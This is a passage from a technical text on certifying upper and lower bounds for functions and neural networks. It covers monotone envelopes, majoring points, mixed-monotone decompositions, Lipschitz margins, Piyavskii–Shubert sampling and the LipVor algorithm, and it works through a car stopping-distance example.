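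Reliability engineers use the corner rule for systems whose components each work with some probability. In a coherent system, repairing a component never makes the system fail, so the system's reliability rises with the reliability of every component. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) gives the example of a bridge network, where five links join two terminals through two intermediate nodes. If the links fail independently and each works with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the network's reliability is at least 0.978, its value at the lower corner, and at most 0.995, its value at the upper corner. The paper uses such bounds to search for confidence limits by repeatedly halving the longest side of a box. For coherent systems with binomial test data, the search reaches any chosen tolerance after finitely many splits.

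### The envelope from scattered samples

One evaluation is enough when the limit is the same for every input. But a car that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead needs a bound for its current speed, and 120 m is too loose to be useful at 10 m/s, so the engineer has to sample more speeds.

A sample xᵢ dominates x if every component of xᵢ is at least the matching component of x. Monotonicity then gives f(x) ≤ f(xᵢ). This holds for every dominating sample, so the smallest of their values is also an upper bound. The same argument from below gives the other half of the envelope:

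U(x) = min { f(xᵢ) : xᵢ ≥ x } and L(x) = max { f(xᵢ) : xᵢ ≤ x }.

These are the tightest bounds that the samples allow. Raising x can only remove samples from the set that dominates it, so U never falls. At a sample, U equals the sampled value, because every other sample that dominates it has a value at least as high. If a sample dominates every point of the domain, U is therefore a non-decreasing function that fits all the data. The true function could be U, so no smaller upper bound is valid. The same argument applies to L with the order reversed.

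Where no sample dominates x, U(x) is infinite. If an engineer tests 299 random speeds, she has no upper bound on the function at speeds above the fastest one she drew. To get one for the whole domain, she has to test the upper corner too, which here is the maximum speed.

When a function has several inputs, many samples may not help bound its value at a given point. Suppose she has measured these stopping distances and wants a bound for a speed of 15 m/s and a reaction time of 1.5 s, where the true distance is 45 m.

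| Speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Bound at 15 m/s and 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | at least 20 m |
| 10 | 2 | 30 | none |
| 20 | 1 | 60 | none |
| 20 | 2 | 80 | at most 80 m |
| 30 | 2 | 150 | at most 150 m |

The envelope runs from 20 to 80 m. The second and third samples don't narrow it, because each has one input higher than the target point's and the other lower.

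A slope limit can make such samples useful. *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (Beliakov, 2026) combines monotonicity with a slope limit. Its upper bound measures the distance from a sample to x using only the inputs that are larger in x, because lowering the others cannot raise the output. If the engineer knows that the stopping distance grows by at most 8 m for each extra m/s, the sample at 10 m/s and 2 s gives an upper bound of 30 + 5 · 8 = 70 m, which is tighter than 80 m.

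Monotonicity alone requires no Lipschitz constant, and it allows jumps. If the brakes suddenly lost half their force above 22 m/s, the stopping distance would jump at that speed, but the upper and lower bounds would still be correct. More samples could narrow the interval of speeds that contains the jump, but the gap between the bounds there would never become smaller than the jump.

### Certain limits on a failure probability

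Monotonicity can also replace the statistical guarantee of the previous section with one that holds with certainty. If an input passes, so does every input it dominates, and if an input fails, so does every input that dominates it. The violation probability is therefore at least the probability of the region known to be unsafe and at most one minus the probability of the region known to be safe.

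Suppose that the limit for the original car is 100 m and that speeds are uniform between 0 and 30 m/s. The car passes at 25 m/s and fails at 30 m/s, so the violation probability is at most 16.7%. Two more checks show that the car fails at 27.5 m/s, with a stopping distance of 103.1 m, and passes at 26.25 m/s, with a stopping distance of 95.2 m. The violation probability is therefore between 8.3% and 12.5%. The true value is 9.9%.

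These limits need no confidence level. If the distribution of speeds changes to another known distribution, the engineer can recompute the probabilities of the same regions without testing the car again. According to *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024), some industrial case studies have used such bounds to guarantee the results of safety analyses. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of failure probabilities* (2010) adds a statistical estimate of the probability between the two limits, which uses the limits as they tighten. With several inputs, the undecided region is a band around the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and shrinking it takes many more checks.

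### Majoring points

The envelope is a table of samples, which may be too large to store in a vehicle or an aircraft. Gauffriau and colleagues replace it with a small neural network that never underestimates the original function f. They prove this from finitely many checks using what they call majoring points.

Majoring points are pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) of an input and a number such that every non-decreasing function g with g(aᵢ) ≥ bᵢ for all i also satisfies g(x) ≥ f(x) at every x in the domain. A single pair can be enough. For the car, (0, 120) works because a non-decreasing g that is at least 120 at standstill is at least 120 everywhere. But such a g is a very poor approximation of the stopping distance.

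Better majoring points come from a cover. Take boxes that together contain the domain, where box i has lower corner yᵢ and upper corner yᵢ′. The majoring points are the pairs (yᵢ, f(yᵢ′)), which combine the lower corner of each box with the function's value at the upper corner. To see why they work, take any x in the domain and a box i that contains it. Then

g(x) ≥ g(yᵢ) ≥ f(yᵢ′) ≥ f(x).

The first inequality holds because g is non-decreasing and x lies above the lower corner. The second is the condition at the majoring point, and the third holds because f is non-decreasing and x lies below the upper corner.

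The car's seven checks divide the range into six intervals, which give the majoring points (0, 7.5), (5, 20), (10, 37.5), (15, 60), (20, 87.5) and (25, 120). A monotone surrogate must therefore return at least 120 m at 25 m/s, where the true distance is 87.5 m.

The proof needs this offset. If g only had to exceed the true distance at each check, it could equal 88 m from 25 m/s to just below 30 m/s and then jump to 121 m. This g would be non-decreasing and pass all the checks, but at 27 m/s it would underestimate the true distance of 99.9 m.

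The surrogate must be monotone too, since otherwise the first inequality fails. An ordinary network could return 120 m at 25 m/s but only 90 m at 27 m/s. This dip is the inverse of the bump in the first section, and no finite number of checks on the surrogate would rule it out. Gauffriau and colleagues prevent such dips by allowing only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions.

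### Choosing the boxes and checking the network

At the lower corner of box i, the surrogate must overestimate f by at least f(yᵢ′) − f(yᵢ). To keep this difference small, Gauffriau and colleagues use an algorithm that makes small boxes only where f rises steeply. It starts with one box around the whole domain and evaluates f at the lower and upper corners. It stops splitting a box if the two values differ by at most a tolerance ε_f, or if the box is smaller than a minimum size ε. Otherwise, it halves the box along every input, which produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes for d inputs, and repeats the tests on each. The size test is needed because a box that contains a jump larger than ε_f would never pass the first test.

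For the car with a tolerance of 20 m, the algorithm ends with nine intervals. The lowest is 7.5 m/s wide, and the top four are each 1.875 m/s wide. Dividing the whole range into intervals of 1.875 m/s would give 16. On a test function with two inputs, an even grid had 22,500 majoring points. The algorithm used 14,898 with a tight tolerance and 3,315 with a looser one.

When the engineer has only a fixed data set and can't evaluate f at new inputs, the method uses the upper half of the envelope, U, in place of f. It also stops splitting a box when it contains too few samples for further splitting to help.

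The engineer then trains the network on the majoring points, penalizing outputs below bᵢ more heavily than outputs above it. Gauffriau and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large network with suitable settings would satisfy every condition if training found the best weights. Since training may not find them, they evaluate the finished network at each majoring point. If its output is at least bᵢ at every one, the network overestimates f on the whole domain, regardless of how well training went. If its output is below bᵢ at any of them, the engineer enlarges the network and trains it again.

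### What the guarantee cost

In a first experiment, the function to be overestimated had one input and large jumps. A plain network trained on values raised by 0.5 had a root-mean-square error of 0.59 on 100,000 test points and still underestimated 0.5% of them. The guaranteed network, trained on an even grid of majoring points, had an error of 0.23 and underestimated none. The printed formula for the function falls slightly on parts of its middle section, probably because of a misplaced minus sign, so the function used in the experiment may have been a little different.

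The main experiment used a six-input simulation code from the aircraft industry. During flight, the aircraft compares the output with a threshold to decide whether it can safely take a certain action. An overestimate makes it act less often than it could, whereas an underestimate could make it act when this is unsafe. Every network in the table except the last was trained on 150,000 samples on a fixed grid. The last was probably trained on a second set of 150,000 samples, drawn at random. The tests used 75,000 points drawn uniformly from the domain.

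| Network | Root-mean-square error | Test points overestimated | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Plain, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Monotone, grid of majoring points | 309.3 | 100% | yes |
| Monotone, adaptive majoring points | 445.7 | not reported | yes |

The plain network was by far the most accurate, but it underestimated about 26,000 of the test points. Raising the training values by 300 removed all the underestimates in the test. The guaranteed network's error was only 2% larger than that of the network trained on the raised values, but about 94 times that of the plain network.

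The 2% probably understates the drawback of the guarantee. Since the plain network's typical error was 3.3, an engineer who trusted the test set might have found that a much smaller increase than 300 was enough. A smaller increase isn't possible for the guaranteed network, because it has to cover the largest rise that the samples permit within each box. A grid of 150,000 points in six inputs has only about seven values per input, so the boxes are large. On average, the function rose by 262.7 from the lower to the upper corner of a box, which accounts for most of the guaranteed network's error. A finer grid would reduce this error, but the number of points grows quickly with the number of inputs.

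The raised plain network and the guaranteed monotone network both overestimated every test point, so the test score could not distinguish them. If the increase of 300 was fixed before the test, the 75,000 passes give 95% confidence that the raised network underestimates at most one in 25,000 uniformly drawn flight conditions. They don't rule out an underestimate in some rare condition, or a higher rate in the conditions that aircraft actually meet. The monotone network's guarantee covers every condition in the domain, provided that the simulation code is monotone. But the guarantee is only about how the network compares with the code, so it doesn't cover errors in the code.

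The adaptive majoring points gave a larger error than the grid, even though there were 110,000 of them. The corners of the adaptive boxes probably lay between the data points, so the method had to use values from samples farther away. Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application but do not give the range of the output, so an error of 309.3 is hard to judge. Storing the network takes 17,088 numbers, about a ninth of the number of samples.

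### Later work on placing the checks

The splitting algorithm, from 2021, was a heuristic with no proof that it uses few points. For functions of one input, *Adaptive approximation of monotone functions* (Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and de Montbrun, 2023) analyses a related algorithm, GreedyBox, and proves that it uses few points. Between each pair of neighbouring samples, the graph of a non-decreasing function lies inside a rectangle. GreedyBox finds the rectangle with the largest area and evaluates the function at the middle of its base.

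The total area of the rectangles limits the average error. For the seven checks on the car, the total area is 600 and the average height is 20 m, so an estimate halfway up each rectangle is wrong by at most 10 m on average. The largest rectangle, between 25 and 30 m/s, has an area of 162.5. Evaluating the car at 27.5 m/s halves this area whatever the result, because the two new rectangles are half as wide and their heights add up to the old height. This lowers the limit on the average error to 8.6 m.

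GreedyBox computes this limit after every evaluation and stops when the limit is small enough. Gaillard and colleagues prove, without assuming continuity, that for every non-decreasing function GreedyBox needs at most a logarithmic factor more evaluations than the minimum for any algorithm with the same guarantee. At a jump, the rectangle stays tall, but its area shrinks as it narrows, so the average error can still become small. The certificate on the average error is therefore weaker than a limit on the error at each input, which the heights of the rectangles still give.

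### Inputs that lower the output

Many functions rise with some inputs and fall with others. If a is the car's deceleration, the stopping distance is v + v²/(2a), which rises with speed and falls as braking becomes stronger. Using −a as the input instead of a makes the function non-decreasing in both inputs, so the corner rule applies again. For speeds from 20 to 30 m/s and decelerations from 4 to 8 m/s², the stopping distance ranges from 45 m, at the lowest speed and strongest braking, to 142.5 m, at the highest speed and weakest braking.

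The envelope and the majoring points carry over in the same way, as long as the engineer knows whether the output rises or falls with each input. Beliakov's software lets the user mark each input as raising the output, lowering it or neither. It also handles functions that fall on one part of the domain and rise on another, such as x² between −1 and 1, if the user specifies where the direction changes.

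Whether the output rises or falls with one input can depend on the other inputs. The product x·z rises with x when z is positive and falls when z is negative. The maximum over a box is still at a corner, because one can start at any point and move each input in turn to whichever end doesn't lower the output. But the engineer doesn't know which corner it is, so with d inputs she may have to check all 2ᵈ corners.

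Far fewer checks are needed if the function is a sum of one-input parts,

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d),

where each part rises or falls throughout its interval. Such a sum is largest at a corner of the box, which is the result from *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* in the first section. The proof takes each part separately: a monotone part is largest at one end of its interval, and no input affects another input's part, so all the parts can be at their largest at once.

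This also shows how to find the right corner with only d + 1 evaluations of f. The engineer evaluates f at the lower corner, then once for each input with only that input raised to its upper end. Each result shows whether raising that input increases the output, and by how much. If f is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, this amount doesn't depend on the other inputs, so adding all the increases to the value at the lower corner gives the exact maximum. With 20 inputs, this takes 21 evaluations, while the box has 1,048,576 corners. The method would be wrong for the stopping distance v + v²/(2a), which is not such a sum, because the effect of weaker braking depends on the speed.

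If the parts of a sum are not monotone, bounding the sum still reduces to bounding each one-input part. This requires another assumption about each part or an analysis of its formula.

### Mixed-monotone functions

A function that rises and falls several times can still be bounded by two evaluations if the engineer has a suitable auxiliary function. Suppose that q(x, z) takes two copies of the input, equals f(x) when both copies are x, never falls when the first copy rises and never rises when the second copy rises. A function f with such a q is called mixed-monotone, and q is its decomposition function. On a box with lower corner a and upper corner b,

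q(a, b) ≤ f(x) ≤ q(b, a).

For the upper bound, raising the first copy of x to b gives f(x) = q(x, x) ≤ q(b, x), and lowering the second to a gives q(b, x) ≤ q(b, a). The lower bound follows in the same way.

The usual way to obtain q is to write f as a difference g − h of two non-decreasing functions and set q(x, z) = g(x) − h(z). This works even for the altered stopping distance e(v) from the first section, which has a bump at 27 m/s. We can write e as g − h, where g is the original stopping distance plus a ramp that rises from 0 to 30 m between 26 and 27 m/s and then stays at 30 m, and h is the same ramp shifted to start at 27 m/s.

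Over the whole range, the two evaluations give limits of −30 and 150 m, but e varies only from 0 to 129.9 m. The bounds are loose because they combine the highest value of g with the lowest value of h, which occur at different speeds. Smaller intervals tighten the bounds. If the engineer cuts the range at 27, 27.5 and 28 m/s and applies the rule to each piece, the upper limit falls to 133.1 m.

The limits also depend on the choice of g and h, since adding the same rising function to both leaves f unchanged but moves the limits further apart. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, prove how tight the limits from a difference of two monotone functions can be. For one input, the gap between the limits is at least the total variation of f, the sum of all its rises and falls. This is because any rise or fall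 in f requires a rise of at least the same size in g or h, and these rises add up to the gap. They also show that a suitable choice of g and h reaches this minimum, and extend the result to several inputs.

The altered stopping distance rises by 129.9 m, falls by 23.5 m and then rises by 13.6 m, for a total variation of 167 m. The best way to write it as a difference of two nondecreasing functions gives limits of −23.5 and 143.5 m, so even this choice requires smaller intervals to bring the upper limit close to the true maximum.

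Almost any function an engineer is likely to meet has such a decomposition, including the wave that passed all seven checks, so knowing that one exists does not rule out such a wave. The engineer needs a specific q that she can evaluate, and a black box provides only f. If she knows that the slope of f is never below −c, she can use q(v) = c·v, because f(v) + c·v is then non-decreasing. On an interval from v₁ to v₂, the rule then gives f(v) ≤ f(v₂) + c·(v₂ − v₁), which is a one-sided Lipschitz bound.

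### Training networks to have tight bounds

For a neural network, the engineer can work out a decomposition from the weights. Meyer (2021) does this for trained networks in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*. The method bounds the outputs of every partial network within the main one and keeps the intersection of the results. It works with any Lipschitz continuous activation function.

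Fingerhut and colleagues instead build the decomposition into the network, whose output is the difference between two monotone subnetworks. To bound the output over a box, they evaluate both subnetworks at two opposite corners. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is a simple function of the weights, so they multiply it by a factor β and add it to the training loss. A larger β favours tight bounds over accurate predictions.

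The tests used a wavy function with six turning points and a model of two connected water tanks. Accuracy is measured by R², where 1 is a perfect fit. Looseness is the gap between the upper and lower limits divided by the range of outputs found by sampling, so 1 is ideal.

| β | Wavy function: accuracy | Wavy function: looseness | Tanks: accuracy | Tanks: looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 | 1.000 | 1.88 |
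| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.02 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.00 | 0.865 | 1.00 |

A small penalty removed nearly all the looseness in the bounds with almost no loss of accuracy. Once the bounds were tight, a larger penalty could only narrow them further by flattening the learned function, which made the predictions worse. The tanks were a favourable case because, with a constant inflow, the next water levels rise with the current ones, so the function to be learned was monotone.

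The bounds also take very little time to compute. Fingerhut and colleagues compared them with CROWN, a verifier that encloses each neuron's response between straight lines, and with α-CROWN, which also optimises the lines. The comparison used small input intervals and networks trained on the wavy function without the penalty. With eight layers, the looseness was 1.05 for the two-corner method, 1.26 for CROWN and 1.002 for α-CROWN. The two-corner method took 0.21 milliseconds and α-CROWN took 4.3 seconds. But with two layers, the two-corner method was much looser than CROWN, at 3.58 against 1.07.

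Part of the advantage comes from the design of the network. Fingerhut and colleagues show that simple interval arithmetic gives exactly the same bounds on these networks, because non-negative weights never mix the upper end of one interval with the lower end of another. In their tests, interval arithmetic took about ten times as long as the two-corner method. They tested only networks that predict numerical values. General decomposition functions might give tighter bounds than a difference of two monotone parts.

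The limits apply to the network, not to the system it approximates. If a network predicts stopping distances and its upper limit is 120 m, the car may still need more than 120 m to stop. For a monotone function, training on majoring points ensures that a monotone network overestimates the function everywhere, so the network's upper limit also holds for the function. This could also work for a reference function g − h if the engineer can evaluate g and h separately and knows that both are monotone. She would train one monotone network to overestimate g and another to underestimate h, and the difference between the two networks would then overestimate g − h everywhere. Gauffriau and colleagues describe underestimation as a straightforward adaptation of their method, but neither they nor Fingerhut and colleagues test this combination.

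## How does a Lipschitz bound extend a guarantee to the whole domain?

A Lipschitz constant limits both rises and falls, so an engineer can use one without knowing whether the output rises or falls with each input. But she needs a numerical value for L. For the car, L = 7 follows from the formula, but for a black box, obtaining a trustworthy L is often the hardest part.

### The margin rule

Suppose she checks an input x and finds a margin of m = M − f(x). At any other input x′, the output is at most f(x) + L·‖x′ − x‖, so it cannot exceed M as long as

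‖x′ − x‖ ≤ m/L.

One check therefore proves the bound throughout a ball of radius m/L. If such balls cover the domain, the bound holds everywhere.

With a limit of 125 m, the check at 25 m/s has a margin of 37.5 m, so it proves that the limit holds for every speed within 5.36 m/s, from 19.6 m/s to the top of the range. The check at 5 m/s has a margin of 117.5 m, so it covers every speed within 16.8 m/s, from 0 to 21.8 m/s. These intervals overlap, so the two checks guarantee the limit over the whole domain.

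Likewise, if the function exceeds the limit by m at a checked input, it also exceeds the limit at every input less than m/L away.

With several inputs, the region that a check covers depends on how the engineer measures distance between inputs. If the reaction time t varies between 0.5 and 2 s, the stopping distance t·v + v²/10 changes by at most 8 m for each m/s of speed and by at most 30 m for each second of reaction time. If 1 m/s and 1 s count as equal distances, a single Lipschitz constant has to be about 31. A check at 15 m/s and 1.25 s gives 41.25 m, which is 118.75 m below a limit of 160 m. At the same reaction time, this check covers speeds up to 3.8 m/s away with the single constant and up to 14.8 m/s away with a separate constant for each input.

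### The Lipschitz envelope

Each check gives an upper bound at every input, and the lowest of these bounds is the upper half of the envelope:

U(x) = min over i of { f(xᵢ) + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ }.

The lower half is the maximum of f(xᵢ) − L·‖x − xᵢ‖. For one input, the upper curve is a zigzag that passes through the checked values and has a peak between each pair of neighbours. If two neighbours are a distance h apart and have values f₁ and f₂, the peak between them has the height

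(f₁ + f₂)/2 + L·h/2.

For the car's checks at 25 and 30 m/s, the peak is 103.75 + 17.5 = 121.25 m, which is below the 125 m limit certified in the first section. With checks only at 0, 15 and 30 m/s, the highest peak is 78.75 + 52.5 = 131.25 m, which is above the limit, so these three checks are not enough to certify it.

The two checks at 5 and 25 m/s give a ceiling of 122.5 m, which is lower than the ceiling from the three evenly spaced checks. A check is most useful where its value plus the possible rise on both sides stays below the limit, and the ends of the range are poor places to check.

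The failure to prove the guarantee with three checks is not evidence of a violation. The envelope is itself a function whose slope never exceeds 7, and it matches all three checked values, but it reaches 131.25 m at 28.4 m/s, where the true stopping distance is 109 m.

### Limits that the function touches

More checks do not always help. Suppose the limit is 120 m, which the car reaches at exactly 30 m/s. The check at 30 m/s has no margin, so it covers only that speed. A check r below 30 m/s has a margin of less than 7r, because the slope stays below 7 until the end of the range. Its ball therefore has a radius of less than r and stops short of 30 m/s. However many checks the engineer makes, a gap remains between the last of these balls and 30 m/s.

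The same happens to any function that rises to its limit less steeply than L, including every smooth function with a rounded peak at the limit. The only exceptions are functions that rise at exactly the slope L. For example, if the distance were 7v and the limit 210 m, a single check at standstill would be enough.

In practice, the engineer needs a limit slightly above the true maximum, and the number of checks grows as the limit gets closer to that maximum. For the car, checks spaced h apart give an upper bound of 120 + h²/20 m. Certifying a limit of 121 m takes eight evenly spaced checks, and certifying 120.01 m takes 69.

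A bound on how fast the slope changes can remove this difficulty. If the slope changes by at most H per m/s, the function between two checks at a and b stays within (H/2)(v − a)(b − v) of the straight line joining them. The car's slope changes by 0.2 per m/s, so checks at 0 and 30 m/s alone give an upper bound of 4v + 0.1v(30 − v). This bound rises throughout the range and ends at 120 m, so two checks certify the 120 m limit, which no finite number of checks could certify from a bound on the slope alone.

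### Sampling where the envelope is highest

Even spacing wastes checks at low speeds, where the car is far from its limit. In 1972, Piyavskii and Shubert independently proposed a better rule, which is to take each new sample where the envelope is highest. The function never rises above the envelope, so no more samples are needed where the envelope is at or below the highest value found so far.

When the function has one input, each new check replaces the highest peak with two peaks, both at the height halfway between the old peak and the new value. The first steps, starting from the two ends of the car's range, are as follows.

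| Speed checked (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Highest peak afterwards (m) | Position of that peak (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 30 | 0 and 120 | 165.0 | 23.57 |
| 23.57 | 79.1 | 122.1 | 17.44 and 29.70 |
| 29.70 | 117.9 | 122.1 | 17.44 |
| 17.44 | 47.8 | 120.004 | near 30 |

Three evaluations are enough to certify the limit of 125 m. After five, the true maximum is known to lie between 120 m, the largest value found, and 120.004 m. An even grid needs 103 evaluations to bound the maximum this tightly.

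The car is a favourable case because its slope reaches L exactly where the function is highest. Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization*, relate the number of evaluations to the share of the domain where the function is close to its maximum. Finding the maximum to within ε takes a number of evaluations proportional to ln(1/ε) when the function has a sharp, straight-sided peak. With d inputs and a rounded peak, the number grows like (1/ε) to the power d/2. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) adds up how far each sampled value falls short of the maximum and shows that this total grows at most in proportion to L·ln T over T evaluations. A version of the algorithm that uses a known limit H on the change of slope keeps the total below a fixed multiple of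 H, however long it runs.

Bouttier and colleagues also weaken the assumption. To bound the maximum, the envelope only has to be valid at one input x\* where the function reaches its maximum, so they require only

f(x) ≥ f(x\*) − L·‖x\* − x‖ for all x in the domain.

The function may jump anywhere else, provided it doesn't fall from its highest point faster than L allows. This condition is enough to bound the worst case, but the envelope then no longer bounds the function at each input.

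The altered car with the bump at 27 m/s violates even this weaker condition. None of the five speeds in the table lies between 26 and 28 m/s, so an engineer who assumes L = 7 gets the same ceiling of 120.004 m for the altered car. Its true maximum is 129.9 m.

Real measurements also contain errors. If each is wrong by at most α, adding α to the upper curve keeps it valid. Random noise has no such limit, so Bouttier and colleagues measure each point several times and average the results. The accuracy then holds only with high probability, and the number of measurements grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

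When a function has many inputs, finding the highest point of the envelope can take a lot of computation. The task is related to constructing a Voronoi diagram, which divides the space into cells according to the nearest sample and takes exponentially more computation as the number of inputs grows. Some algorithms therefore use looser envelopes that are constant on each box of a fixed subdivision. This makes the next point to evaluate easy to find, but Bouttier and colleagues expect it to require more evaluations.

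### Testing whether the balls cover the domain

In *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024) use a Voronoi diagram to turn the margin rule into an algorithm called LipVor. It certifies that a function f is positive on a closed and bounded domain. An upper limit M on the output fits this form, because f ≤ M wherever M − f is positive.

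At each checked point p, f is above zero by f(p), so it stays positive inside the ball of radius f(p)/L around p. To test whether these balls cover the domain, LipVor computes the Voronoi cell of each point and finds the corner farthest from that point. If every ball reaches beyond the farthest corner of its own cell, each ball contains its cell, so together they cover the domain.

This test is sufficient but not necessary, because a neighbouring ball may cover the corner that a point's own ball misses. The car's seven checks certify 125 m by the envelope but fail the Voronoi test. The cell of the check at 30 m/s begins at 27.5 m/s, while its ball has a radius of only 0.71 m/s. The ball around 25 m/s covers the rest of that cell, but the test checks each cell only against its own point's ball. LipVor would add checks at 27.5 and then 28.75 m/s, after which all nine cells pass.

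When the test fails, LipVor picks a cell that isn't fully covered by its own ball and adds the cell's farthest corner as a new point. It usually prefers a corner that few other balls cover and whose parent point has a large value, since the new ball is then likely to be large. With some probability, it instead picks a corner whose parent point has a small value, because counterexamples are more likely there.

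The user also sets a small threshold ε. LipVor stops with a certificate when the Voronoi test passes, or with a counterexample when some f(p) is below ε. A counterexample with a value between 0 and ε doesn't show that f is ever negative, only that the margin fell below the user's threshold.

The threshold guarantees that the algorithm ends. Until it finds a counterexample, every ball has a radius of at least ε/L, and each added point lies outside the ball of its nearest predecessor. The added points are therefore at least ε/L apart, so balls of half that radius around them don't overlap. The number of these smaller balls that fit into the slightly enlarged domain limits the number of steps:

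N ≤ volume of the domain extended by ε/(2L) / volume of a ball of radius ε/(2L).

### Certifying that a trained network is monotone

Polo-Molina and colleagues use LipVor mainly to certify monotonicity. If the derivative of a network's output with respect to one input is positive everywhere, the output rises with that input, so they take this derivative as the function f. For several inputs, each point has one radius per input, and they use the smallest.

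The constant L must now limit how fast the derivative changes, so it bounds the network's curvature. Polo-Molina and colleagues calculate an upper bound on L from the network's weights, so the certificate needs access to those weights even though LipVor itself only evaluates points. The activation functions must be smooth, like the S-shaped tanh, because kinks can make the network's derivative jump.

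For the car's formula, evaluating the slope once is enough. The slope is 4 at 15 m/s and changes by at most 0.2 per m/s, so it stays positive at every speed less than 20 m/s from 15 m/s, which includes the whole range.

In the first case study, the two ends of a metal rod grow steadily hotter. The temperature rises with time at every position, so a network that predicts it from position and time should be monotone in time. Polo-Molina and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden neurons on a few points from a set of 30 noisy temperatures, and penalised it whenever the derivative at a training point fell below 0.1. The bound on L was 17.58. LipVor found its first counterexample after 22 iterations. After 700, it had found 36 counterexamples and certified 66.2% of the domain. The derivative was negative near the middle of the rod at the earliest times.

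They then trained the network further, applying the penalty at the counterexamples as well. The second run certified the whole domain after 581 iterations, and the average error on the test data fell slightly, from 0.0166 to 0.0158. They chose this example because the first network failed, which did not happen with most other random data sets.

The true temperature would fail the same test. The rod starts at a uniform temperature, so its interior is not yet warming at the first instant, which means the time derivative there is zero. LipVor can certify the network only because the network predicts that the interior starts warming slightly too early.

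The second case study uses data on 488 job candidates, with four scores from psychologists as inputs and an overall suitability rating as the output. A higher score should never lower the rating. For a network with two hidden layers of five neurons, the bound on L was 0.91. LipVor started from ten training points and certified the network as monotone in all four inputs after 423 iterations. The formula for N gives a limit of about 33,700 iterations with ε = 0.1, the value used in training.

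The four-input network took fewer iterations than the two-input one, probably because its L was nineteen times smaller, which makes the balls larger. Both networks are tiny by current standards. A network certified by LipVor could replace the one with non-negative weights in the previous section's majoring-point method, because that method's proof only requires the surrogate to be monotone.

### Bounding the error of a surrogate

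When a surrogate g replaces an expensive function f, the engineer needs a bound on the difference between them. Let K_f and K_g be their Lipschitz constants. In the worst case, the two functions move in opposite directions, so f − g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K_f + K_g. If xᵢ is the checked input nearest to x, then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + (K_f + K_g)·‖x − xᵢ‖.

To prove that the surrogate g never underestimates f, the engineer can require g to exceed f at every checked point by at least (K_f + K_g) times the distance from that point to the farthest input in its cell. K_f and K_g are the Lipschitz constants of f and g, so a steep surrogate needs a larger margin even if it is accurate.

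This margin can be far too large. Suppose the surrogate joins the car's seven checked values with straight lines. It never underestimates the stopping distance and overestimates it by at most 0.625 m. Its steepest slope is 6.5, so the two Lipschitz constants sum to 13.5. Inputs lie up to 2.5 m/s from the nearest checked speed, so the required margin is 13.5 × 2.5 = 33.75 m. The margin is this large because it allows for the surrogate falling while the function rises, but here both rise together.

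Comparing the surrogate directly with the envelope avoids much of this waste. At 27.5 m/s, the checks and the slope limit of 7 place the true value between 102.5 and 105 m. The surrogate returns 103.75 m, so it is wrong by at most 1.25 m at that speed. To cover all the speeds in between, the engineer still needs K_g or the surrogate's formula, but she can evaluate a fast surrogate on a very fine grid, which makes the extra term small.

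In *Towards instance-dependent approximation guarantees for scientific machine learning using Lipschitz neural networks*, Novello, Gauchy and colleagues apply the rule to networks trained with a built-in limit on K_g. On two test functions with two inputs and 10,000 samples, the bounds (0.098 and 0.53) were close to the largest errors that dense sampling found (0.087 and 0.42).

A heat problem with six inputs was much harder. The network predicts the steady-state temperature at any position on a plate from the position's two coordinates and four numbers describing the conditions at the plate's edges. The data came from 5,000 simulations on a 32 by 32 grid, or 5.12 million points. The largest observed error was 0.17.

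| Method | Points used | Time (s) | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voronoi diagram in all six inputs | 20,000 | over 3,000 | 84 |
| Voronoi diagram in the four edge inputs only | 5.12 million | 1.7 | 1.63 |
| Separate grid of 7.5 million cells | 512,000 | 117 | 1.30 |
| Separate grid of 7.5 million cells | 5.12 million | 465 | 1.20 |

The second method works because every simulation uses the same positions. The distance to the nearest sample then splits into a known part for the regular grid and a part for the four randomly drawn inputs, so only these four need a Voronoi diagram. Instead of using a diagram, the third method finds the sample nearest to the centre of each grid cell, then allows for the distance from the centre to the rest of the cell. At the centre, it also uses the actual change in the surrogate's output instead of K_g times the distance.

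Even the best bound is about seven times the largest observed error. If the four edge inputs, which range from 0 to 1, are the edge temperatures, every settled temperature also lies between 0 and 1. Always guessing 0.5 would then guarantee an error of at most 0.5, so a bound of 1.20 would be of no practical use. Novello and colleagues don't report how they obtained K_f for the plate. If they estimated it from the data, the bounds are only as reliable as that estimate.

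### Repairing a bound that holds only at the samples

The bound on a difference is more useful when the engineer can analyse the slope of the difference directly. Suppose she wants a straight line that never exceeds the car's stopping distance. The line 4.5v − 30 meets the checked values at 15 and 20 m/s and lies below the other five. Between those two speeds, it is too high, with the largest error, 0.625 m, at 17.5 m/s. Lowering the line by 0.625 m makes it a valid lower bound for the whole range.

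Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* to prove that rotating, shifting, scaling or shearing an image does not change a classifier's answer. As the rotation angle changes, each pixel's value follows a curve with bends and kinks. A neural network verifier cannot handle these curves directly, so it needs simple bounds that enclose them.

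For each pixel, Batten and colleagues compute its value at randomly chosen angles. They then fit a lower bound made of two straight pieces, using one linear program for each. Each program keeps its piece at or below all the sampled values and as close as possible to those in its part of the angle range. They fit the upper bound in the same way. At this stage, the bounds are guaranteed to hold only at the sampled angles.

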